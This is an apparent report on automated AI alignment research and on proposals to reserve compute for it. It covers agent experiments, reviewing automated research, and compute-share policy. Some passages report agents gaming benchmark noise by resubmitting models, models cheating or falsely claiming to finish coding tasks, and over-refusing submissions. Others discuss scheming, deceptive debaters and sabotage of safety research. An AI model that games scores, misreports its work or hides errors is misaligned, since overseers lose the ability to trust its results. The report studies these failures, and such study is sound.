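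One of the two questions, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was an alignment question about whether a model's persona (its stable patterns of behaviour) can be divided into traits that researchers can measure and adjust in the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, which is a reliability problem only loosely related to alignment.

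The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the detector paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). Neither agent had much trouble with the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

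When those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents gave up ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then settled for something weaker. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one approach after five hours. The detector agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the runs, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

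The persona agent did find something that interested the original authors. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. A human team could follow up a lead like that, even if the paper reporting it was poor.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, but the AI reviewers raised similar objections, so bias alone is unlikely to explain the criticism. The agents had to hand something in, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated the detector test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's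 Codex software, and saw mostly the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### Did more compute buy better research?

None of the studies gave agents steadily larger budgets for the same research problem, so the evidence on returns comes mainly from what happened during each run.

In Chen and colleagues' main runs, the agents reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Part of the later gain may be luck, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a normal distribution, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score.

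Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods ranked higher on the leaderboard produced better behaviour. For each of two failures, they audited four methods from across the ranking using Petri, where lower scores are safer. Without training against deception, the model scored 7.5. A mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4 and the top method to 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top method 2.1. Nearly all of the improvement had come by the middle of the ranking. Beyond that point, the benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything that matters, or models this small may not be able to get much safer. Returns could also be logarithmic, with each equal gain needing a multiple of the previous effort. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations.

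The largest runs used far more compute, with twelve agents, each with eight H100s, spending a week training one larger model to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. The score is the share of behaviours that improved multiplied by the geometric mean of the gap closed on those behaviours, so a score of 20 can mean that the agents closed a fifth of the gap on all ten.

| Model in training | After 2 hours | After 1 day | By day 3 | Final |
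|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of their 112 later submissions beat it. Almost half of the week's compute therefore did not raise the score. On the smaller model, the score was still rising slowly on the last day. One submission for that model scored much higher, at 48, but the checks rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Every submission that scored between 21.6 and 48 failed for the same reason. More attempts might eventually find a method that reaches these scores without making the model less useful, but the agents did not find one in a week.

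Making more attempts also did not make up for a poor choice of methods. In a test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted one team to plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but let it build any training data within the usual rules. This team proposed more methods than any other in the comparison but closed only 4.5 percent of the gap, while a team without that restriction closed 26.4 percent.

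The effect of adding agents is unknown, because neither Anthropic study compared teams of different sizes. Wen and colleagues' directed and undirected teams both had nine agents but got very different scores, so the way a team divides its work can matter a great deal. Their best score was also close to the maximum of 1, so a larger budget could hardly have raised it.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents had the opposite problem and left most of their inference budgets unspent. The persona agent used just over a third of its budget and the detector agent about 40 percent. After both agents handed in weak papers, the researchers gave them an extra day. The persona agent used it for a nine-hour experiment on a new method, which failed, and the detector agent's final draft still got a "Weak Reject" from its own reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and had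 little left when it began to test its preferred solution on a larger scale. A bigger budget might have helped that run, but better planning would have helped too.

More reasoning at each step seemed to help. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the reviewers. The team tentatively concludes that more reasoning might improve the results further, while more time or a larger budget would not change much. But they also revised the agents' instructions between the trial and main runs, which may explain part of the improvement.

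All these experiments used far less compute than a reservation of the size under discussion would provide. A week with 96 chips comes to about 16,000 chip-hours, which the 55,000-chip reservation in the earlier example would supply in about 18 minutes. Nobody has published a test of what automated alignment researchers achieve at anything like that scale. The small runs suggest that a developer would gain little by using the whole reservation for more attempts at the same few benchmarks. Spreading it over many problems looks more promising, if people can supply enough problems with trustworthy measures of success.

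### What the experiments leave out

The successes so far are in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, and they concern failures that people had already described and measured. The persona question is the only open-ended alignment question in the three studies.

The agents had little part in deciding what to measure. People chose the benchmarks for the August study and checked each one by hand, reading roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses. Wen and colleagues expect designing such evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, which would make it one of the human tasks that limit research in Tadepalli's model. None of the experiments required agents to discover a failure that nobody had described, or to build a measure for a failure so rare that ordinary testing would miss it.

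The evidence also doesn't cover slow experiments. Agents in the main August runs could try 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and each test of a repair would then take days too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well do after alignment training.

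The agents also did not work on finding out what a model knows but does not report, a problem that Chen and colleagues set aside as hard to supervise, partly because errors in such research can go unnoticed. The agents often used a model's internal activations as a tool, but nobody asked them to explain how the model works. None of the three studies included conceptual research, such as working out what it would take to trust a system more capable than its overseers. To test agents on conceptual research, researchers would first need reviewers who could agree on what counts as progress.

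## What would limit the good that more compute could do?

Reserved compute would run agents and experiments, but someone still has to judge whether the results are right. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, then at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could fail at this step. Even if no agent sabotages the work on purpose, they argue, the research could end in a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe.

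### How honest mistakes could get through

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of models in which each helps to align the next. People and many copies of the current model study its successor, then combine their evidence into one overall probability that the successor is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the model after it. A developer that finds no way to align the successor at least knows it has failed, but one that misjudges the successor doesn't know, and relies on that model for evidence about the next one.

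The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks are those where experts can agree on the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, which is often harmless. Nearly everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, even though few could define exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research includes many of them. Developers can't test a possibly dangerous model by putting it where it could do serious harm, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models made to misbehave. They must then judge how far each result applies to the real model.

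Scientists have often made errors of judgement and later corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because the developer could deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. This applies much less to today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. They are concerned about later models, on which nobody can yet test the methods.

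They also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than those of human researchers, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a reviewer might never think to check file names. Later, agents may invent the measures that other agents optimise, and one flawed measure could then spoil all the work that depends on it.

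Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. But people caught these cases, so the figures are evidence that models tend to produce false results, not that such results get past careful reviewers.

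### Ten papers with one assumption

Copies of the same model share weights, training data and any biases their training rewarded, so a thousand agents can all make the same mistake. Human reviewers share biases too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming. Together, the papers are weaker evidence than they appear if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

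A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and a study is reassuring 90 percent of the time if the model is safe and 30 percent of the time if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a study is reassuring 90 percent of the time whether the model is safe or not. The chance of ten reassuring results is then

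if the model is scheming: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035

if the model is safe: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

and the probability of scheming is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.349), or about 1 in 11.

A thousand more studies based on the same theory would leave it at 1 in 11. Research that reduced the doubt about the theory itself from 10 percent to 1 percent would bring it down to about 1 in 100. A developer that used its reserved compute to repeat one kind of study could therefore become far more confident without much more reason to be. It would do better to use the compute for different methods and for direct tests of the assumptions they share.

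Real researchers would not know the 10 percent figure, and might not know that the papers shared an assumption. An agent could simplify the problem by picking the few papers that matter most, but people would then be relying on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues point to safety engineering, where specialists draw up networks of probabilities to show which pieces of evidence depend on each other.

People already find it hard to turn mixed evidence into an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey of staff who work with its models as evidence on the risks of automated research. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the survey provides "little evidence about the level of overall risk". It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and said it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers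 to such questions.

### Two remedies and their gaps

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people are bad at judging. The first is to train them on related tasks that people can judge, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then design a better one. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict misleading results. Researchers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task.

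The second is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone. Most versions split a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides only the point that the outcome depends on. Some of the easier questions will still be matters of judgement. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another.

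Debate has a further weakness, which Geoffrey Irving, one of the four researchers, described to 80,000 Hours. Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, ran experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. If the honest debater objected that there must be one, the dishonest debater could demand to know where it was. Barnes had fixed several earlier problems with the method, but Irving said there was still no good solution to this one.

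### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can already judge a large part of alignment research well. Research is easiest to judge when the only question is whether a number went up, and hardest when it is conceptual, because people often keep disagreeing about it. Much alignment research falls between the two and resembles biology or physics, where researchers run an experiment, interpret it and test what the interpretation predicts. People have a good record of judging such work. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over biologists, since they can inspect and alter a model directly and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

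His plan is to automate this empirical work first and use much of it to find better ways of judging the rest. Agents could test, for example, whether AI help lets physicists from other fields reproduce a recent result in string theory that the model has never seen. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether people find more of them with AI help. When people can't judge the research itself, they can study the system that produced it. If training a model on problems at the first level of difficulty also improves its answers at the second, that is some evidence about its answers at the third, which nobody can grade.

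Bowkis and colleagues propose very similar experiments, using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, or finished research that a model has not seen. The two sides differ mainly on how far to trust the results when nobody knows the answer. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against one weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. He fears something similar will happen when models become more capable than the people who judge them. Carlsmith aims only for agents as good as the best human researchers, whose work should be easier to judge than a superintelligence's. But he accepts that a safety case for such agents is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate. That task worries Bowkis and colleagues most, and people would still have to do it under Carlsmith's plan, though perhaps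 with better tools.

All of this becomes harder if the agents are deceptive. Carlsmith compares reviewing code from a careless employee with reviewing code from one who wants the company to fail. A review that catches ordinary bugs may miss deliberately hidden ones. Deceptive agents could place errors where the checks are weakest, hold back good ideas, or behave well in tests meant to show whether people can trust them. Scientific reviewers have rarely had to deal with sabotage, so their good record is less reassuring here. Carlsmith would consider using such agents only as a temporary measure, for work that people can check very thoroughly.

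### Human review as a third input

In the harmonic-mean example, an automated team could buy both labour (L) and experiments (E) with compute. Adding a fixed amount of human review (V) changes the result. With equal weights, output is

R = 3 / (1/L + 1/E + 1/V).

| Labour and experiments, each | Human review | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 150 |
| 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 800 | 100 | 240 |
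| unlimited | 100 | 300 |
| 800 | 200 | 400 |

Doubling labour and experiments raises output to 150, rather than the 200 it would reach if no review were needed. After three doublings output is 240, and no amount of compute can raise it above 300. From 240, doubling compute again would raise output to only 267, while doubling the number of reviewers instead would raise it to 400.

The ceiling of 300 depends on how easily the other inputs can make up for a lack of review, which nobody has measured. If ρ were −0.2 instead of −1, the ceiling would be 24,300, too high to matter. If nothing could make up for a lack of review, output would stay at 100 however much compute the team had.

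Capability research probably needs less human judgement than alignment research does. A commenter replying to Carlsmith online argued that developers can ultimately measure capability progress by revenue or chip production, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. If so, doubling the compute for both fields would speed up capability research more. Even if a developer gave alignment a generous share of its chips, alignment could still fall behind for lack of reviewers.

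The formula also treats review as a quantity of work and assumes the work is done well. A team with 100 hours for review can give ten papers ten hours each, or a thousand papers six minutes each. More reviewers would solve the shortage of time, but they would not help with an error that all of them are inclined to miss.

### How much of the reviewing can AI do?

AI reviewers are already good at finding specific mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. They evidently tended to miss different errors, which is encouraging given the worry about shared mistakes. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information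 instead of inserting something false. An alignment paper could have the same fault if it left out a failed run or a condition that nobody tested.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the test can't show how much human time such tools would save. A system that flagged every sentence would catch every error but save no work. A person also thought of the errors, so they may be easier to find than those left by agents that have learned to satisfy reviewers.

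AI reviewers seem weaker at judging what matters. AAAI, a large AI conference, generated AI reviews for its 2026 edition in less than 24 hours. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people who answered an optional survey preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI reviewers had trouble ranking problems by importance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for checking the code, and one thought this was the only thing they did better than the human reviewers.

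It would be fairly natural to divide the work of review between people and AI. If AI took over half the work of each review, the same people could cover twice as many results, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 300 to 600. If it took over nine tenths, the ceiling would be 3,000. That would be a very large gain, but people would be left with the judgements that are hardest to make and check.

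People would also have to choose which research to look at. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes software for overseeing AI-written research and a trial of it on a collection of such papers. An automated reviewer gave most of the papers middling scores, so the scores were little help in deciding which ones people should read closely.

Human experts don't always agree either. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts used a common rubric to judge 280 runs of AI-assisted social science. Their average agreement was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study counts a run as an oversight success when the person in charge spots a design flaw and refuses to approve the work. That is a sensible way to measure safety, but a rejected run still uses compute and yields no usable finding.

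### What has to be ready before the compute

A developer that plans a reservation should therefore work out how many results its people can check. In the earlier example, 27,500 chips supplied the equivalent of 1,650 to 20,000 researchers, even if only one in a hundred agent-days was useful. If each of these researchers finished one result a month and a person needed a day to check it, the developer would need about 80 to 950 full-time reviewers. AI help could reduce that number, but few organisations have close to that many reviewers. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026 to work on alignment with heavy use of automation, hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff of all kinds within two years.

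Money alone would not produce these reviewers quickly. Resolution says that people acquire the judgement they need through long experience and close mentoring, and that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much funding the field can use. It does not plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring, and concedes that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. A developer that expects to need reviewers in two years has reason to start training them now.

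Methods of review also need testing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking one team to hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them with AI help, which would show what kinds of error get through. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new papers, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This would give reviewers much less to read, but it wouldn't make the conclusions any safer if the research rests on a false assumption, because a faithful summary would repeat that assumption.

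Such tests need material, but Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train agents on and few experts to give them feedback. Some of the tests Bowkis and colleagues propose would use drafts, meeting notes and code from finished projects to see whether an agent can continue from a point the researchers had reached. Alignment teams could start keeping such records now and exclude them from training data. Carlsmith also warns that AI systems tend to be much better at tasks for which people have done the tedious work of building interfaces, tools and training methods. Developers may not make this effort for alignment, which brings in less money than coding.

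Much of the tooling is ordinary engineering. After its agents tried to game their scores, Anthropic concluded that automated researchers need evaluations they cannot tamper with, and people who inspect their methods as well as their results. Resolution plans tools that let a model check its work against a model from a different family, which should reduce shared mistakes. It also wants to combine experiments with mathematical theory, to have two ways to catch a false result. A computer can verify a proof, but the proofs will be about simplified models of AI, and Resolution doesn't expect them to give full confidence on their own. Resolution is betting on automation but is not confident that the approach will work in time.

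Lack of time is the obstacle that preparation can ease but not remove. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through a large amount of automated alignment research while AI capability is growing explosively, even with agents good enough to do the work. Most of the preparation needs comparatively little compute, and developers can begin it with the models they already have. If they wait until the reserved chips are available, they will be training reviewers and testing their checks during the crunch period, which lasts only 18 months in Gan's scenario.

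## How much compute has been proposed, and what would release it?

The most detailed proposal would eventually give safety research a quarter of a developer's total compute. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. These figures are not directly comparable because the proposal's share is of all compute, not just research compute, and the two are based on different definitions of safety work.

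### What safety research gets now

Anthropic published its estimate, which covers 13 to 20 July, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (explaining how a model works internally) and evaluations as examples of the safety work. Evaluations can test a model's capabilities as well as its behavior, so alignment research may have received less than 6 percent.

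Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company classified compute as capability compute when it helped safety and capability equally. The effect of this rule depends on how much research serves both purposes, and the AI Futures Project expects that most of it does. The estimate also covers only one week, which is a small sample. If a large training run was under way that week, safety's share would look low even if the safety teams were using as many chips as usual.

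A lab can give safety research a low share of its compute without neglecting it. Anthropic points out that this research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Some of it also relies more on human expertise than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports. But automation will make this a weaker reason for a low share, because agents need chips to supply expertise.

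Safety's share of the research compute that AI agents directed was higher, at about 12 percent. This may be because safety teams hand more of their work to agents, or because people still launch the largest training runs themselves, which would leave a lot of capability compute out of this total.

Most proposals express their percentages as a share of a developer's total compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic divided its chips the same way in July, safety research had about 4 percent of its total compute.

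In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of the fuller disclosure they want from developers. Their hypothetical developer uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. Another 2 percent serves customers but also feeds back into training. Classifiers that check for misuse use 4 percent, 7 percent is idle, and 4 percent goes to research with minimal effects on capability.

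That last 4 percent is similar to the estimate for Anthropic, but the definitions differ. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's rule apparently allows work that mainly helps safety to count as safety research even if it also improves capability somewhat. The same developer could report a much smaller safety share under Dean and Larsen's definition than under Anthropic's. A company that promised 10 percent without choosing a definition could later choose the one that required it to shift the least compute to safety.

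### A quarter for safety, most of the rest for customers

The AI Futures Project proposes legally requiring developers to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research that they publish and at least 70 percent for outside customers. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. The publication rule is meant to discourage companies from presenting capability research as safety research.

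The safety minimum would start much lower, at around 5 percent, so that a developer that effectively spent all of it on capability would do little harm. Regulators would adjust the rules until the compute seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum. The group recommends a pilot of roughly 5 to 20 percent now. By the estimate above, Anthropic would already be close to the bottom of that range if it published the work.

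The AI Futures Project gives a worked example in which both full minimums apply once AI can fully automate software engineering. It assumes that the safety research also advances capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, as if a fifth of the safety compute had gone to capability research. This spillover raises the effective capability share from 5 to 10 percent.

In Dean and Larsen's example without pacing, capability takes 66 percent of compute, including the customer traffic that feeds training. Cutting that share to 10 percent would slow capability research to about 15 percent of its previous speed if compute supplied all the labour and experiments. If people still did part of the work, and each 1 percent cut in compute slowed research by about 0.67 percent, as Ho and Whitfill's central figure implies, research would run at about 28 percent of its previous speed. Both estimates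 are rough, and neither includes the further slowdown from delaying better AI researchers that would have sped up the work.

The AI Futures Project expects most of the time gained by reserving a constant percentage of compute to come at relatively low capability levels. It would prefer to gain that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more useful alignment research. It therefore considers a well-run limit on assessed risk better than fixed shares, although fixed shares are easier to check.

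In Dean and Larsen's own, milder example of pacing, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent. The difference between 5 and 20 percent matters a great deal to a developer, which would have four times as much compute for staying competitive at 20 percent. It might matter less for safety research, whose share depends on how the developer divides the compute taken from capability research.

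### Proposals that fix no share of compute

The if-then rule from the Institute for Progress would have the government encourage companies to move staff as well as compute to other work once their automated research passed the risk threshold. That work could include serving users, making models safer, developing new applications, or making society more resilient to AI, so a company could comply by serving more customers while giving alignment research nothing. The think tank leaves open what the best allocation is and whether the US government should try to influence it.

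It also leaves the threshold to later analysis, but gives a good political reason for having one. Some people oppose pacing because they doubt that automation will speed up AI progress much. They can still accept a rule that applies only if it does, since they expect the rule never to take effect.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Their proposal predates most of the evidence on automated research and sets no condition that would trigger the spending. It also applies to budgets rather than compute, and budgets include salaries, so a developer could meet the target by hiring people.

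Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also states his proposal in money, but wants outside funders to provide it. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, he proposes grants that grow in steps if the recipient shows that automated safety research can use the money. The first grant might be $5 million for a year, including $3 million for compute. The organisation and the funder would agree beforehand on a "scaling condition", by default a graph of money spent against some reasonable measure of safety. The measure could be the number of distinct, seriously misaligned features that interpretability tools find in a model, with a human expert judging their quality.

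If the results convinced both sides, the funder would add $14 million, including $10 million to scale up the research. The next condition might be four more points on the graph with little or no sign of diminishing returns. Meeting it, perhaps only a few months later, would release $108 million, $100 million of it for scaling. The share for running the research would rise from 60 percent in the first grant to 93 percent in the last, much as one would expect when a project limited by labour becomes limited by compute.

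The 2026 experiments suggest that the second condition would be hard to meet. In Chen and colleagues' week-long runs, the agents' score on the larger model stopped rising about halfway through. A funder who saw this would have reason to stop, and Hobbhahn's condition would have worked as intended, because more money for the same search would probably have achieved little.

One objection is that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Hobbhahn accepts that this may happen to every measure anyone tries, and would treat that as a reason to end the programme concerned. But this works only if someone notices that the measures have failed, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that reviewers miss. A commenter on the proposal argues that $100 million is a substantial part of all the money available for reducing existential risk from AI, so success on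 the measure ought to mean solving a substantial part of the problem.

Hobbhahn considers monitoring and control the clearest candidates for such grants, because researchers can generate data in bulk and set attacking models against defending ones. His organisation is building a monitoring product, so it would stand to gain. He calls automated conceptual alignment research the "holy grail" but thinks current models are bad at it, and he expects many grants for it to fail early.

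| Proposal | Amount | Base | What releases it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 25 percent for safety, starting near 5 | All the developer's compute | Fully automated coding in the worked example; a pilot could start now | The developer, or nonprofits to which it donates compute |
| Institute for Progress | Not fixed | Compute and staff in the riskiest automated research | A threshold of severe risk | The developer |
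| Science article, 2024 | At least a third | AI research budgets | Nothing further | Whoever funds the research |
| Hobbhahn | $5 million, then $14 million, then $108 million | Funders' money | Evidence that more spending improves safety | Nonprofits, universities or companies |

### What a quarter would amount to

The earlier calculation put OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. For a developer of that size, a quarter of compute would be 275,000 chips, or 6.6 million chip-hours a day. The starting minimum of 5 percent would be 55,000 chips, and the 4 percent estimated for Anthropic would be 44,000.

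By the same calculation, about 480,000 of the developer's chips were used for inference. If all of these served customers, a 70 percent minimum for serving customers would require another 290,000. Capability research would be left with 55,000 chips, about a tenth of what it had before. If the safety minimum applied only to the 620,000 chips not used for inference, a quarter would be 155,000, which is 120,000 fewer than a quarter of all the developer's chips. That difference is nearly three times what safety research would have at Anthropic's present share.

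Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, so a quarter of OpenAI's compute would be about 2.5 to 4 percent of the world total. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of that total. Even if all five met the 25 percent minimum, safety research would probably get less than an eighth of the world's AI compute.

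Hobbhahn's largest grant, $100 million, is small by comparison. Anthropic spent an average of roughly $49 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the grant would have covered about two days of that spending, or eight days of a 25 percent share. It would still be very large for an organisation outside the developers, which could use it to show whether a method is worth running on a developer's chips.

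People may not be able to check what 275,000 chips produce. Under the assumptions used earlier for 27,500 chips running agents, 275,000 chips would supply the equivalent of about 8,000 to 100,000 researchers, and the developer would need roughly 400 to 4,750 full-time reviewers. The AI Futures Project proposes starting near 5 percent mainly to limit the harm from disguised capability research, but the shortage of reviewers is at least as good a reason to start there.

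### Which research speeds up first

Capability research will probably speed up before most alignment research, because it has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering and less on new insights, which suits agents like those Kirgis and colleagues tested. Some alignment research, such as monitoring and repairing well-measured failures, also gives agents a number to improve, so it may speed up along with capability research while conceptual work falls further behind.

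This order makes it hard to choose a trigger. Suppose capability research speeds up steadily over 18 months until it is ten times as fast, the increase Gan assumes for a given amount of compute. If the trigger were a tenfold speed-up, alignment researchers would receive the compute at the end of the 18 months. By then, the developer would have done capability research that would have taken almost six years at the original pace.

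Waiting for alignment research to become ten times faster could be even worse. Suppose alignment research speeds up along the same path as capability research, but six months later. If capability research kept accelerating at the same rate, the developer would do another seven and a half years' worth of it during those six months. The six-month gap is hypothetical, but the amount of capability research done during any gap grows quickly with its length, because the gap comes when that research is fastest.

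Such a trigger might also never fire. Once agents do most of the work, alignment research can't speed up without more chips, but the reservation would withhold those chips until the research had sped up. Hobbhahn's proposal avoids this problem because the first $5 million pays for the evidence that releases the next grant. A developer could do the same by giving alignment research a small standing share of its compute.

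A trigger tied to capability can instead release the compute before agents can use it well for alignment research. Agents might do all of a developer's coding but still abandon good alignment ideas after one bad test. If the developer then had to give a quarter of its chips to safety research, it might fill the quota with thousands of attempts at the same benchmarks. Human researchers also need to run experiments and could use some of the chips well, but probably not 275,000 of them. If the research produced little, the developer's leaders could more easily argue for taking the chips back.

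The AI Futures Project still sees reasons to start early. A government that plans to wait for full automation of coding may change its mind in the meantime. By the time people agree that AI has reached that milestone, it may also have passed more dangerous ones. Early pacing would set a precedent and give regulators practice. Some members of the group clearly favour aggressive pacing today and others are neutral or only weakly in favour, but all support a moderate pilot.

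### Can anyone tell when the condition is met?

The group defines full automation of coding as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer which option it would pick. The members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index might be easier to use. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. A reservation could start when the index reaches, for example, 50 percent, but at that rate the index might pass the threshold between two reports. Claude also does much of the measuring. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026),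 Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how they were done, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated each one was.

A trigger could also depend on the speed of progress. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If a reservation were set to begin when progress reached twice its earlier speed, this evidence could not settle whether it had begun. People who wanted to delay and people who wanted the compute could each cite the end of the interval that supported them.

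Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, already has a threshold of this kind. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the policy alongside her colleagues' report and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had apparently been crossed. Mowshowitz notes that only about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

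When a trigger fires also depends on which models are measured. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with the unreleased models that METR could include. In August, according to the Institute for Progress, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking still showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. A trigger based on public models would therefore fire later than one based on the developer's internal models, possibly months after the developer knew of the acceleration.

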